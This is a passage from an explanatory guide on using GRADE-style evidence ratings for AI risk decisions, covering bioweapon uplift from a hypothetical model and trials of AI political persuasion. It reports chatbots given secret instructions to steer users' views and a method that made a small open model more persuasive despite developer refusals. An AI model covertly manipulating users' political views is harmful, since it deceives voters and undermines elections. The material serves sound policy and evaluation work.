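| Completion of a harmless laboratory task | Deaths from deliberate outbreaks | 9, taken from the deaths |
| A would-be attacker obtaining a working weapon | Partly deaths, partly a harm in itself | 8 |
| Deaths and serious injuries from deliberate outbreaks | Itself | 9 |
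| Time that M saves vaccine researchers | Deaths that new vaccines prevent | 9, taken from the deaths |
| Other research that needs M's weights | Itself | 6 |
| The cost of guarding the weights and screening users | Itself | 4 |
| Hobbyists' pleasure in running M at home | Itself | 2 |

The two tests and the researchers' time are surrogates, so the panel removes them from the list of outcomes but keeps them as possible sources of evidence. It also drops the hobbyists, which leaves five outcomes: deaths from outbreaks, weapons obtained, deaths prevented, other research and the cost of restriction.

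The benefits of publishing M are often the same outcomes as the harms of withholding it. If publishing M would save vaccine researchers a year, withholding it would delay them by a year, and the panel should count that year only once.

The downsides are easier to overlook when the decision is about a safeguard. Suppose a filter screens 10 million biology questions a month, of which 100 come from people planning an attack. If it blocks 95% of the dangerous questions and 0.5% of the others, it stops 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. A panel that listed misuse as its only outcome would judge the filter almost completely successful. Some of the blocked harmless questions would be trivial, but others might come from people working on treatments.

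### How to treat a surrogate

A surrogate gets the same importance rating as the outcome it stands for, but the evidence is rated less certain because it is indirect. The vaccine committee applied this rule to JYNNEOS, a vaccine against smallpox and related viruses. CDC lists the outcome as prevention of disease and rates it critical, although the evidence was antibody levels in vaccinated people's blood. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of two heart-valve procedures whose outcome was "heart failure symptoms as inferred from mitral valve area". The matching row for M would be "deaths from deliberate outbreaks, as inferred from a laboratory task".

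Without the rule, a panel might rate the test score as an outcome in its own right, give it a 3, and discard the only evidence available. It might also rate the score 9 without naming the deaths, and then forget that nobody had measured any deaths.

How many levels to subtract depends on how likely the real outcome is to change when the surrogate does. In patients with kidney failure, abnormal calcium and phosphate concentrations can lead to fractures. Guyatt and colleagues would rate down by two levels for evidence from calcium and phosphate measurements, but perhaps by only one for evidence from bone density, which may predict fractures better. If several surrogates are available, CDC advises starting with the least indirect one.

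Evidence from a large, well-run trial of the laboratory task would start at high certainty. The rating might drop one level, to moderate, for whether attackers could obtain a weapon. It should probably drop two levels, to low, for deaths, because an attacker also has to want to use the weapon and manage to release it. If too few graduates succeeded for a precise result, each rating would drop another level, to low for weapons and very low for deaths.

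Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. Half can already plan one unaided, and 1% of that half succeed, so there are 5 attacks. With M's help, the other 500 learn to plan one too, so the share who pass a planning test doubles from 50% to 100%. But these people needed help with the easiest stage, and only 0.1% of them complete the remaining stages. That adds half an attack on average, so the number of attacks rises by only 10%.

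A surrogate can also understate the danger. If M mainly helps with the last stages of an attack, a test of planning will miss most of its effect. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by testing whether a model can provide information at five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. These are still tests of information, and OpenAI calls its automated tests "proxies". It sets a score for each in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a danger threshold.

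In medicine, researchers can check whether a surrogate is reliable by running a later trial that measures deaths or fractures. The results have often been disappointing, which is why Guyatt and colleagues are so wary of surrogates. Nobody can check a virology test against a set of AI-assisted attacks, so for now we can only reason about how its results relate to deaths.

### Changing the ratings after seeing the evidence

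The panel reviews its ratings once the evidence is in. CDC allows changes at that stage and again when the committee makes its recommendation.

Schünemann and colleagues give the example of screening for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. A panel would probably start by rating death from any cause as critical. Suppose the trials show that screening clearly reduces deaths from aneurysms, but don't establish whether it reduces deaths overall. If the reduction in aneurysm deaths is convincing enough to justify screening, the panel no longer needs to know the effect on overall deaths and can take that outcome off the critical list.

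A panel may also stop treating a feared side effect as critical after finding that it is very rare. This reasoning is risky for AI because the absence of attacks so far is much weaker evidence of rarity than a large drug trial can provide. Five years without an attack are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of attack as high as 45%. A rare outcome can also be a large one. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that an outbreak kills 10 million people amounts to an expected 100 deaths a year.

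The panel should give a written reason for any such change, because it could otherwise reclassify an inconvenient outcome to reach the conclusion it wants. Schünemann and colleagues expect these changes to be rare.

### Severe, catastrophic and systemic

AI companies and lawmakers seldom use a nine-point scale. They usually define a class of very bad outcomes and apply their strictest rules to it. (SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.)

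| Document | Term | Where the line is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No number; existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" are examples |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds |
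| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risk | No number; significant effects on the EU market, or on health, safety, rights or society, that can spread at scale |

An attack that killed 200 people with a model's expert help would count as catastrophic under California's legal definition, but it would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and probably short of Anthropic's threshold for catastrophe. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and addresses legal definitions such as California's in separate documents. For novel weapons, however, it specifies events at least as bad as COVID-19.

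The two numerical definitions also weigh financial damage against deaths and injuries differently. California's definition treats $1 billion in damage as equivalent to 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $20 million per person. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's figure is about $100 million per person. Relative to its threshold for deaths and injuries, OpenAI's financial threshold is therefore about five times as high as California's.

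Severity is only one of the five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it most closely:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be large enough to meet the definition in the table.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools like those of 2021.
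- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

The second criterion conflicts with GRADE, under which a panel keeps an important outcome even if nobody can measure it. OpenAI reduces the conflict with a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that may be dangerous but don't yet meet all five criteria. This list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. The list resembles the empty rows in a GRADE table, but the capabilities on it have no High or Critical thresholds that would delay a release.

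Even before looking at the evidence, two careful groups can disagree about whether an outcome belongs on the list. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, arguing that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria and that many need society-wide solutions. It still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it still investigates influence operations. But the EU Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

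### Harms that are common or gradual

A definition based on a single disaster can leave out much harm. Critical outcomes in medicine need not be dramatic, and Cochrane includes frequent minor side effects, the burdens of treatment and costs among them.

The chatbot in the earlier example has 500 million users and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them a year, or 5,000 people. A model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing an outbreak that kills 5 million also has an expected 5,000 victims a year. SB 53 would cover the outbreak if the model had given expert-level help, but not the chatbot's harms, since they come from thousands of separate incidents. Under OpenAI's criteria, the chatbot's harms might count as severe and still not qualify because they are gradual.

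There are good reasons to treat the two differently. A company can notice a common harm while it is still fairly small and change its product, but changing the product after an outbreak would be too late. A disaster can also overwhelm hospitals and governments, so 5 million deaths at once may do more damage than the same number spread over centuries. A framework that covered every harm might be bad at preventing the worst ones. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with lesser harms through other policies.

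But a company won't necessarily correct a harm just because it can, especially if the cause is a feature that users enjoy. Slow changes, such as a loss of skills or of trust in the news, may also be hard to attribute to AI until they are far advanced. The omission seems reasonable in a framework built to prevent catastrophes, but it would be a mistake in a PICO question about launching a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people, where common harms may be the best reason not to launch. A panel should therefore choose outcomes that fit the decision rather than copy them from a company's safety framework.

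Another advantage of common harms is that researchers can count them. A panel could reach moderate certainty about a chatbot's effect on its users' sleep, but it cannot hope to do so for mass death.

### When the worst outcome has no direct evidence

A panel that makes a recommendation also rates the overall certainty of the evidence, which is set to the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with preventive antibiotics for patients on ventilators. Good trials show that the antibiotics reduce infections, but the evidence on whether they promote resistant bacteria is weak. The same studies therefore give low overall certainty if the panel considers resistance critical, and high overall certainty if it considers resistance important but not critical.

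For M, the ratings might look like this:

| Outcome | Importance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries from deliberate outbreaks | 9 | Very low |
| Deaths that new vaccines prevent | 9 | Low |
| A would-be attacker obtaining a working weapon | 8 | Low |
| Other research that needs M's weights | 6 | Moderate |
| The cost of guarding the weights and screening users | 4 | Moderate |

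Overall certainty is very low because nobody has observed mass deaths from an AI-assisted biological attack. A larger laboratory trial could raise the third row to moderate without changing the overall rating. Nearly every assessment of a capable model that lists mass death as a critical outcome will get the same overall rating, so the rating isn't much help in choosing between a well-studied model and a barely studied one.

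Weak models may be an exception. If a model can't help anybody with any stage of an attack, it probably won't increase deaths either, so the panel has less reason to rate down for indirectness. This reasoning holds only if the tests bring out everything the model can do. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users keep finding better ways to get help from it.

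Systematic reviewers rate each outcome separately without giving an overall rating, which Guyatt and colleagues consider relevant only when somebody is making recommendations. A scientific report on AI risk that makes no recommendations can therefore give moderate certainty for laboratory skill and very low certainty for deaths without combining them. The company still has to decide about M, however, and the separate ratings alone don't determine that decision.

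### Leaving out what the decision doesn't need

A panel can avoid a very low overall rating by asking whether it needs the uncertain outcome at all. Statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, clearly reduce heart attacks and strokes in people at high risk. In the example that Schünemann and colleagues give, the evidence that they also reduce deaths from heart disease was only of moderate quality. But most people would take a statin to avoid a heart attack or a stroke, so the panel can ignore the uncertainty about deaths and rate overall certainty as high. Similarly, under CDC's rule, an outcome with no evidence doesn't lower the overall rating if the working group feels able to make a recommendation without it.

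This works for M only if the panel recommends withholding the weights. If a trial showed that M enabled many graduates to complete the laboratory steps, the panel might recommend withholding them without knowing how many people would die. To recommend publication, it has to believe that deaths won't rise by an unacceptable amount, and it lacks evidence on deaths. The same condition applies in the statin example, where the panel can ignore deaths from heart disease only if statins are very unlikely to increase them.

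### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

A panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, as with rapid antibiotics for severe infection, but *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) allows this only in special circumstances. Schünemann and colleagues list five. In the one that resembles the problem with AI, high-quality evidence shows that a treatment has modest benefits, and weak evidence suggests that it might do catastrophic harm. Their example is testosterone for men who have prostate cancer or are at risk of it. It moderately improves bone density and muscle strength but might make the cancer worse, so a panel may strongly recommend against it despite the weak evidence of harm.

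What the five circumstances have in common is that the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Suppose that withholding M for a year would cost 100 lives through slower vaccine research, and that an outbreak would kill 1 million people. Publishing M then costs more lives than it saves if it raises the chance of an outbreak by more than

100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 percentage points

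If the evidence is so poor that the increase could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1 point, the panel can't tell which choice saves more lives. But wrongly publishing M could do far more harm than wrongly withholding it. If the increase is 0.001 points, publication would cause 10 expected deaths, 90 fewer than withholding M. If it is 1 point, publication would cause 10,000, which is 9,900 more than withholding it. The company could also publish M later if it withholds it now, but it couldn't undo publication.

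Taken too far, this argument would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a catastrophe that would outweigh the benefits. The panel therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence for the harm, and OpenAI's plausibility criterion is a reasonable start. The testosterone example also depends on good evidence that the benefits are modest. If M might save 20,000 lives a year, withholding it could be the larger mistake.

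### Choosing a nearer outcome openly

A panel can instead base its decision on an outcome closer to what researchers can measure, such as whether would-be attackers obtain a working weapon. OpenAI already does this in its High threshold for biology, which doesn't require an estimate of deaths. The evidence is then less indirect, and better studies can change the overall rating.

A nearer outcome must matter in itself, or it is only a surrogate. A working weapon probably qualifies, because its owner could use it for blackmail and a government might have to evacuate a city even if nobody released anything. A score on a virology test doesn't qualify, because nobody would mind high scores that had no further consequences. The panel should also state that it has left deaths out of the overall rating and explain why, so that readers don't mistake moderate certainty about weapons for moderate certainty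 about deaths.

Perhaps the most useful approach is to split the path to the final outcome into separate questions. NHMRC suggests this for chemicals in drinking water. Rather than ask what level is safe, a panel can ask whether the chemical is toxic in the laboratory, how much of it reaches people who drink the water, whether that exposure is linked to illness, and what would reduce the exposure. The corresponding questions for M would be:

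| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Certainty within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Does M help people complete the laboratory steps? | Randomised trials | Moderate or high |
| Could people who complete the steps make a weapon? | Past weapons programmes and expert judgement | Low |
| How many of those people would try? | Police and intelligence records | Very low or low |
| Would withholding M stop them? | Studies of how easily people switch to other models | Low |

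The final answer about deaths is still no more certain than the weakest of the four answers. But the company can now see that another laboratory trial would improve only the first. Paying to find out how many people would try, or whether they would use another model instead, might help it more with the decision.

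## A full example on political persuasion

Does conversation with an AI model change voters' views in a way that threatens elections? This question makes a good example because researchers have tested whether such conversations change views in large randomised trials with several comparators. Whether those changes threaten elections is much harder to answer.

The question should start from a decision. Suppose an election regulator is deciding whether to restrict campaigns' use of chatbots that argue for a candidate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that American campaigns in 2026 were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

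### The PICO sheet

| Line | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All registered voters, including those who avoid politics | Every vote counts, and people who volunteer for studies may be easier to persuade |
| Intervention | An invitation to a text conversation with a named, current AI model that argues for one candidate | Campaigns can only invite voters, and most may ignore the invitation |
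| Comparator | The adverts and human canvassers that the same money would buy | Campaigns would probably return to these if the regulator banned the chatbots |
| Outcomes | Attitude after the conversation, attitude weeks later, vote cast, election result, political polarisation | The regulator cares mainly about votes and results, and lower polarisation is a possible benefit |
| Smallest effect that matters | 1 percentage point of the vote | A shift of this size could decide a close election |

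The last line is a value judgement. For scale, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Written out, the question is:

*Among registered voters, does inviting people to a text conversation with a current AI model that argues for one candidate raise that candidate's share of the vote by at least 1 percentage point more than spending the same money on adverts and canvassers?*

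A comparator with no political message would suit this decision poorly, because voters in a contested election constantly hear from campaigns and would keep hearing from them after a chatbot ban.

The sheet doesn't cover voters who ask an ordinary chatbot for advice. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans use AI for election information, and that chatbots get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates. Because a technology company controls these chatbots and the voter starts the conversation, the regulator would need a second sheet with a different comparator.

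### Compared with no message or a fixed one

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

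People who talked with the leading models moved 8.6 to 11.8 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. Other participants read a fixed 200-word message written by an AI model. A conversation moved people more than the message did, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5, so the message alone must have moved people by about 7 points, or roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

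Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their American studies may not have been able to detect a 3-point gap, or the advantage of conversation may depend on the model and the issue.

### Compared with adverts and human persuaders

The regulator's comparator is what campaigns already do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two American trials that made this comparison. In the first, with 5,198 people, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. In the second, 5,267 people talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, watched a real campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds, or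 received a placebo. The effects of the chatbot and the adverts differed by 0.1 points across three issues, with a 95% interval of about 2 points either way.

That answer soon went out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 trial of four newer models with 12,988 people. On immigration, the models raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign advert by 13.5, a difference of 6.8 points.

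The researchers also meant the trial to include an advert against a higher minimum wage, but the video appeared as a blank page, so they used the advert's effect from their earlier study. That effect was 9.7 points, but adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants reduced it to 5.9. The models' effect was 13.6 points, so the adjustment nearly doubled AI's advantage over the advert, from 3.9 points to 7.7. The immigration result is more trustworthy because it didn't rely on an estimate from another study.

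Better models may not fully explain the change. The newer chatbots also had different instructions and wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the earlier advert trial.

Length seems to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, again with British participants. The main trials of attitudes included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. AI moved participants' attitudes 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

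The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, whether or not they are true. Canvassers might do better face to face than in this study, where they had to type.

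### One question, many answers

| Comparator | Trial | AI's lead, in points | Measured as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasive conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 8.6 to 11.8 | Average agreement, 0 to 100 |
| Fixed AI-written message | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 2.9 to 3.6 | Average agreement, 0 to 100 |
| Ordinary people | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 8.2 | Average agreement, 0 to 100 |
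| Professional canvassers | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5.9 | Average agreement, 0 to 100 |
| Coached elite debaters | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4.1 | Average agreement, 0 to 100 |
| Campaign adverts, older models | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | −0.1 | Share who support a policy |
| Campaign advert, newer models | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 6.8 | Share who support a policy |

Someone could use this table to support "AI moves opinion by 12 points" or "AI is no better than an advert", and both would be accurate reports of a trial.

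The last column matters because "percentage points" has two meanings here. A 10-point rise in average agreement could mean that everyone moved slightly and nobody changed sides, while a 10-point rise in the share who support a policy means a net gain of one person in ten. The two measures can differ a lot for the same conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field trial in which one openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, about 12% of the scale's length. On one question from that scale, the share who took the chatbot's side rose by 21 percentage points.

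### Weeks later and in ordinary use

Much of the effect fades. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that about 5 of the original 13 points remained after five weeks, for both the chatbot and the video. The 2026 comparison with human persuaders had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI 1.5 points ahead (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). The effect may still last long enough to influence an election, because a campaign can hold its conversations in the final week.

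Those trials paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues tried to find out what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The main comparator was the same chatbot without those instructions.

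The secret arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. On a hypothetical ballot about a basic income of $1,500 a month, they shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7).

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, and the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even so, 40% of the people with the altered chatbot never saw basic income mentioned. Rarity isn't the only reason, though. The estimated effect on people who did get the argument was still only about a fifth as large as the effect of an open conversation, probably because a passing mention is a weak argument.

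This is indirect evidence for the regulator's sheet, because a campaign's chatbot would argue openly. It is more useful for the second sheet, which covers companies that might quietly steer their users.

### From attitudes to votes

None of these trials measured votes cast. The closest evidence on candidates is a trial by Lin and colleagues, which Vargiu and Nai describe. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by only 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. Opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies, so the policy trials probably overstate the effect on votes for president.

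*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour instead. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversation with AI had large effects, raising the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. But the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best of the eight approaches at changing attitudes, but the worst at getting signatures. A regulator who ranked chatbots by their effect on attitudes could therefore misjudge which ones have the most effect on behaviour.

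The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. If voting works the same way, AI might do more to get a candidate's supporters to the polls than to convert opponents. But voting can take much longer than signing a petition, so the result may not carry over.

As with any offer of access to a model, the effect on an election also depends on how many people take it up. If conversations change the vote share by 5 points among the people who have them, a fifth of all voters would need to have one to move the result by 1 point. Early figures suggest campaigns are far below that level. When Chen and colleagues advertised a paid political chat through Meta, Facebook's parent company, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, and with the same 5-point effect, showing the advert to 100,000 people would change about 44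 votes, far below the regulator's threshold of 1,000. These figures could change quickly if people came to rely on chatbots for political news.

### Rating the outcomes

A panel might rate the outcomes like this, with the comparator from the sheet:

| Outcome | Importance | Certainty | Main reason for the certainty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude after the conversation | 3 | Moderate | The trials were large and randomised, but they paid people to take part |
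| Attitude weeks later | 5 | Low | The same problem applies, and the interval for AI's lead includes 1 point |
| Vote cast | 8 | Very low | Researchers measured attitudes and petitions, not votes |
| Election result | 9 | Very low | It also depends on reach, the closeness of the race and rival campaigns |
| Lower polarisation | 5 | Low | The chatbots tested had a different aim from a campaign's |

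The importance ratings are invented, and the first two treat attitudes as outcomes in their own right. A lasting change in opinion gets a 5 because politicians respond to opinion between elections, while a change that disappears by the next day hardly matters. If we treated attitudes as a surrogate for votes, they would get an 8, but with lower certainty.

The evidence on votes starts at high certainty. It loses two levels because the link between attitudes and votes is weak, and at least one more because studies of paid participants can't measure how many voters would accept an invitation. The election result is even more uncertain because, for example, the effects might largely cancel out if both sides use equally good chatbots.

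The last row comes from *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025). In two online trials in the United States, AI reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine and immigration policy. The reduction in the first trial was 20 percentage points and lasted a month. A chatbot working for a candidate might well have the opposite effect.

### What a regulator, a developer and a campaign would conclude

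The regulator would find fairly good evidence that a conversation with a current model changes minds more than an advert or a typed conversation with a person. It would find no good evidence either way on whether these conversations change election results. The effect seems to be limited by how many people the conversations reach, so a sensible first step would be to require campaigns to report how many AI conversations they hold. The regulator could also pay for a trial that measures votes. Official records in many American states show who voted but never for whom, so researchers would have to randomly assign whole districts to see an effect on the vote count.

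Requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI probably wouldn't make them much less persuasive. In the first trial by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI. A warning may work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed a general warning to randomly selected people before a persuasive conversation and concluded that it offers some protection.

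A developer faces a different decision, such as whether an update needs new safeguards against political persuasion, so it should use its previous model as the comparator. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. A developer can evidently make a model more persuasive through later training, perhaps without meaning to. Updates are worth testing for this even at a company such as OpenAI, which no longer tracks persuasion in its Preparedness Framework.

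But the developer's refusals would only partly restrict campaigns. The same researchers trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of several replies from a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A campaign deciding what to buy would compare chatbots with adverts. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for adverts. This result depends heavily on their assumption that an advert is only 1% as effective in real life as in a survey, while a chatbot keeps its full effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from 12 experts. With the experts' median of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

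Raising money looks more promising. In the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who talked with AI gave Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who talked with professional fundraisers. The effect on a new donation had disappeared about four and a half months later, but a fundraiser already has the first donation by then. The campaign can be more certain about donations than about votes because the trials measured donations directly, but political donors may respond differently from people giving away a study bonus.

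### A checklist for someone else's question

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines that funders, journals and policymakers can use to review a trial. It is quicker to check the trial's research question for five faults, and the persuasion research provides an example of each.

| Fault | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator unnamed | "More persuasive" or "raises the risk", with no "than" | "AI shifts opinion by 12 points", without mentioning that the other group had no persuasive conversation |
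| Comparator changed between claim and evidence | The claim names an alternative that nobody in the trial received | Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, about the trials by Lin and colleagues, who took their advert figures from earlier studies |
| Comparator out of date | People now have better alternatives than the trial's comparison group had | Human canvassers without AI, if rival campaigns already use AI texting |
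| Outcomes picked after the results | The headline figure isn't in the registered plan | The hypothetical ballot that Velez and colleagues openly label as a later addition |
| Surrogate reported as harm | The conclusion is about votes or attacks, but the data are survey answers or test scores | The "cost per vote" that Chen and colleagues calculated from support for a policy |

Evidence with a fault can still be useful. A reader can often repair the claim by restating it with the comparator and outcome that the researchers used, and then ask whether it still matters for the decision. For instance, "$48 per vote" becomes "$48 per additional person who says that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition", which a campaign may not want to pay for.
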